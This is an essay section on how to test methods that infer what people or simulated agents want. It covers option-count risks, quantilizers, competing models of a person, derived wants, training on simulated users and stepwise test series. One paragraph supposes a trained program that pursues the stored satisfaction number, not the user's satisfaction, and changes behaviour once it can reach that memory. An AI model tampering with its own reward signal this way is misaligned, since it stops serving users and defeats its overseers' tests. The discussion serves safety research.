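The number of options an AI chooses from makes a large difference. Suppose an inferred reward is right about 999 options in 1,000 but gives the highest score to the other one, which people would hate. An AI that picks the highest-scoring option out of 10 has about a 1% chance of picking a bad one. With 10,000 options, the chance is over 99.99%. The inferred reward is equally accurate in both cases, so a tester who measured only its average accuracy would miss the danger. A test would need about 3,000 options to have a 95% chance of including even one bad option.

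This argument depends on the type of error. Suppose instead that the options' true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that each estimate has a random error with the same standard deviation. Picking the highest estimate then gives an average true value of about 1.1 with 10 options and 2.7 with 10,000. The AI overestimates how good its choice is, but more options still help. The danger comes from large errors in a few options. Such errors are likely for options very unlike those in the training data.

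An AI could also search less aggressively. A *quantilizer* picks at random from the highest-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. In the first example, about 10 of the 10,000 options are bad. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% chooses a bad one about 10% of the time, and one that picks from the top 20% does so about 0.5% of the time. But it also passes up the best option when the reward is right.

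Testers can make a small system more demanding by deliberately adding bad options. A wrong reward is then less likely to pass by luck.

### When several descriptions of a person fit

A tester can compare the reward inferred for a simulated agent with the reward the agent was given. Steiner argues in *Goodhart: Endgame* that people have no single set of true values to use for such a comparison. A person is a physical system, and an observer has to choose how to model that system before inferring what it wants. Several models may fit the same facts but disagree about what the person wants. Steiner thinks more than one of these models can be acceptable, so the observer need not treat them as guesses about one hidden truth.

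Two models could explain a smoker who often talks about quitting. In one, the smoker wants to quit but is addicted. In the other, the smoker wants to smoke and also likes to complain about it. Both can predict the same smoking and complaints, but an AI acting on the first model would hide the cigarettes, while an AI acting on the second would buy more.

Steiner would have the AI choose between models partly by learning how the person wants others to interpret them. This is circular, since the AI has to interpret the person to learn that. He accepts this and thinks people may want an AI to understand them in a particular way without giving a deeper reason.

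He also wants AI systems to avoid pushing the world into strange situations where different models of people's preferences start to diverge. A commenter replied that this is not always possible, because the future differs from the past and people will want AI to invent new technology.

If Steiner is right, no result with people would be exactly equivalent to recovering 95% of planted rewards. This matters less for wants that appear in every reasonable model of a person, such as the smoker's wish to avoid lung cancer. Tests with a planted reward are most relevant to these wants.

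For other wants, testers could check whether a method detects that several answers fit. The thermostat already provides such a test, because the weight on discomfort that fits its behaviour depends on what the designer believed about the heater. A method should fail this test if it confidently reports a single weight from the thermostat's behaviour alone.

### Wants that come from other wants

People also have wants that they never get the chance to show. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want one either, because the cousin presumably values health and knows that scorpions are dangerous. De Font-Reaulx argues that an AI could infer many wants this way, from a person's other wants and beliefs.

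He writes the value of an outcome as the sum of its own reward and the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to her, she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 20% to 5%, and the injection itself is worth −2. Then

value of the vaccine = −2 + (0.20 − 0.05) × 100 = 13.

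A method might explain a woman's choice to get vaccinated by giving vaccination a reward of 13. If the flu then died out, the vaccine would be worth −2 to her, but an AI using the inferred reward would keep vaccinating her. An AI whose method attributed the 13 to protection from the flu would stop. It could also predict that she would avoid an infectious colleague, even if it had never seen her do so.

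De Font-Reaulx thinks the usual methods hide this structure because they give each outcome a number without recording why the person values it. Simple agents have some of this structure. In the corridor, reaching cell 4 is useful only because it leads to cell 5, and Q reflects this. But the observer already knows the layout, and the agent has no opinions about places it has never been. With Miriam, the observer also has to infer what she believes about vaccines.

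This difference could make people easier to learn from than simple agents, because inferring one want helps predict many others. A method that uses these connections might work well on a person even if it does badly on a bacterium. But the scorpion is an easy example, since nearly everyone values health and the danger is obvious. Predicting whether someone would take a drug that removed grief is much harder, because their basic wants may conflict and they may not know what living without grief would be like.

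Testers could build this structure into a simulated agent too. They could reward the agent only for health and give it beliefs about how 50 foods affect its health. The method would get the agent's choices among 40 of the foods and have to predict its choices among the other 10. The agent's beliefs could be false. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help people act on false beliefs, for example by helping someone get cigarettes if they smoke only because they think it is harmless.

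### Practising on simulated agents first

Researchers could train a program on many simulated agents so that it learns to infer what they want, instead of giving it a formula for how people choose. One proposal puts the program in a wide range of virtual worlds, each with a simulated user who has a known goal. The program's score depends on how well it satisfies the user's original goal, so changing the user's mind doesn't raise the score. After enough training, the program would work with real people.

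OpenAI's robot hand is an example to follow for carrying results over from simple systems to more complex agents. OpenAI trained the hand in simulations with many different physical settings, such as the amount of friction. The hand then worked in the real world without being given the correct settings.

Critics of the proposal objected that skill at inferring simulated agents' goals might not carry over to people. For example, if none of the simulated agents has an unwanted addiction, the program may learn that people who smoke and complain about it want to do both. Designers can add addicted agents, but they have to decide which agents count as addicted and which are enjoying themselves, so the program learns the designers' assumptions about people.

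The robot hand was also an easier case because engineers knew roughly how much friction to expect, so they could choose a range that probably included the real value. Nobody knows whether people fall within the range covered by a set of simulated users. To find out, researchers would need to know a good deal about how people's wants work, which brings back the extrapolator's circle.

Another objection is that tests in the virtual worlds may not show which goal the program has learned. It might learn to satisfy users, or to increase the number in the computer's memory that records their satisfaction. Both goals lead to the same behaviour as long as the program cannot access that memory. If it later gained access, a program with the second goal could behave very differently, even after a perfect record in the virtual worlds.

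Researchers could measure how well the program handles unfamiliar users. With ten kinds of simulated user, they could train it on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat this with each kind left out in turn. Consistent success would be better evidence that the program can handle new users than success on the kinds it was trained on. But the same designers would probably have written all ten, so all ten may share traits that real people lack.

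### Adding one feature at a time

A series of tests can show which features cause trouble for a method. For example, the tester could start with a simulated customer who chooses between a tea shop and a coffee shop, with a reward of 10 for tea and 6 for coffee, and then add one feature at a time:

| Added feature | What the customer does | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| None | Knows both shops and usually buys tea | |
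| False beliefs | Buys coffee because it wrongly thinks the tea shop is closed | The method reports a preference for coffee |
| Learning | Tries both shops several times before settling on tea | The method reports only a slight preference for tea |
| Changing goals | Starts to prefer coffee halfway through | The method reports that it likes both equally throughout |
| Reflection | Comes to prefer coffee but would remove that preference if it could | The method reports only the preference for coffee |

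Suppose a method finds the right preference in 95% of runs with the basic customer, 93% when the customer has false beliefs, 92% when the customer learns, and 55% when the customer's goals change. Guessing would give 50%. Changing goals are a problem for this method, but the score does not show why. The tester can give the method a correct model of how goals change. If it then succeeds, the original fault was misspecification. If it still fails, the tester can give it far more data. If that doesn't help, and the program has no bugs, the behaviour may not contain enough information to identify the preference.

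The result also suggests studying how often and how quickly people's tastes change, which researchers can do without a complete theory of human wants. The method may still be useful if tastes usually stay stable for years and it needs only a week of data. But if tastes change within a day, its 95% result with the basic customer is irrelevant. This approach applies Steel's strategy to value learning, using the test series to identify where to make the comparison.

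The tester should also combine features. Four features give 16 combinations, including the basic customer with none of them. A method may handle false beliefs and learning separately but fail when the customer learns from a misleading review. Even a method that succeeds on all 16 has been tested only on the listed features, and assuming that people have no others that matter would be simple induction.

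Reflection is the hardest feature to score. If the customer likes coffee but would rather not like it, the programmer knows both facts exactly, but still has to decide whether the right answer is the customer's actual taste or the one it would choose. Two testers who decide differently will give the same method opposite scores, and no further detail about the customer's program can settle which of them is right.
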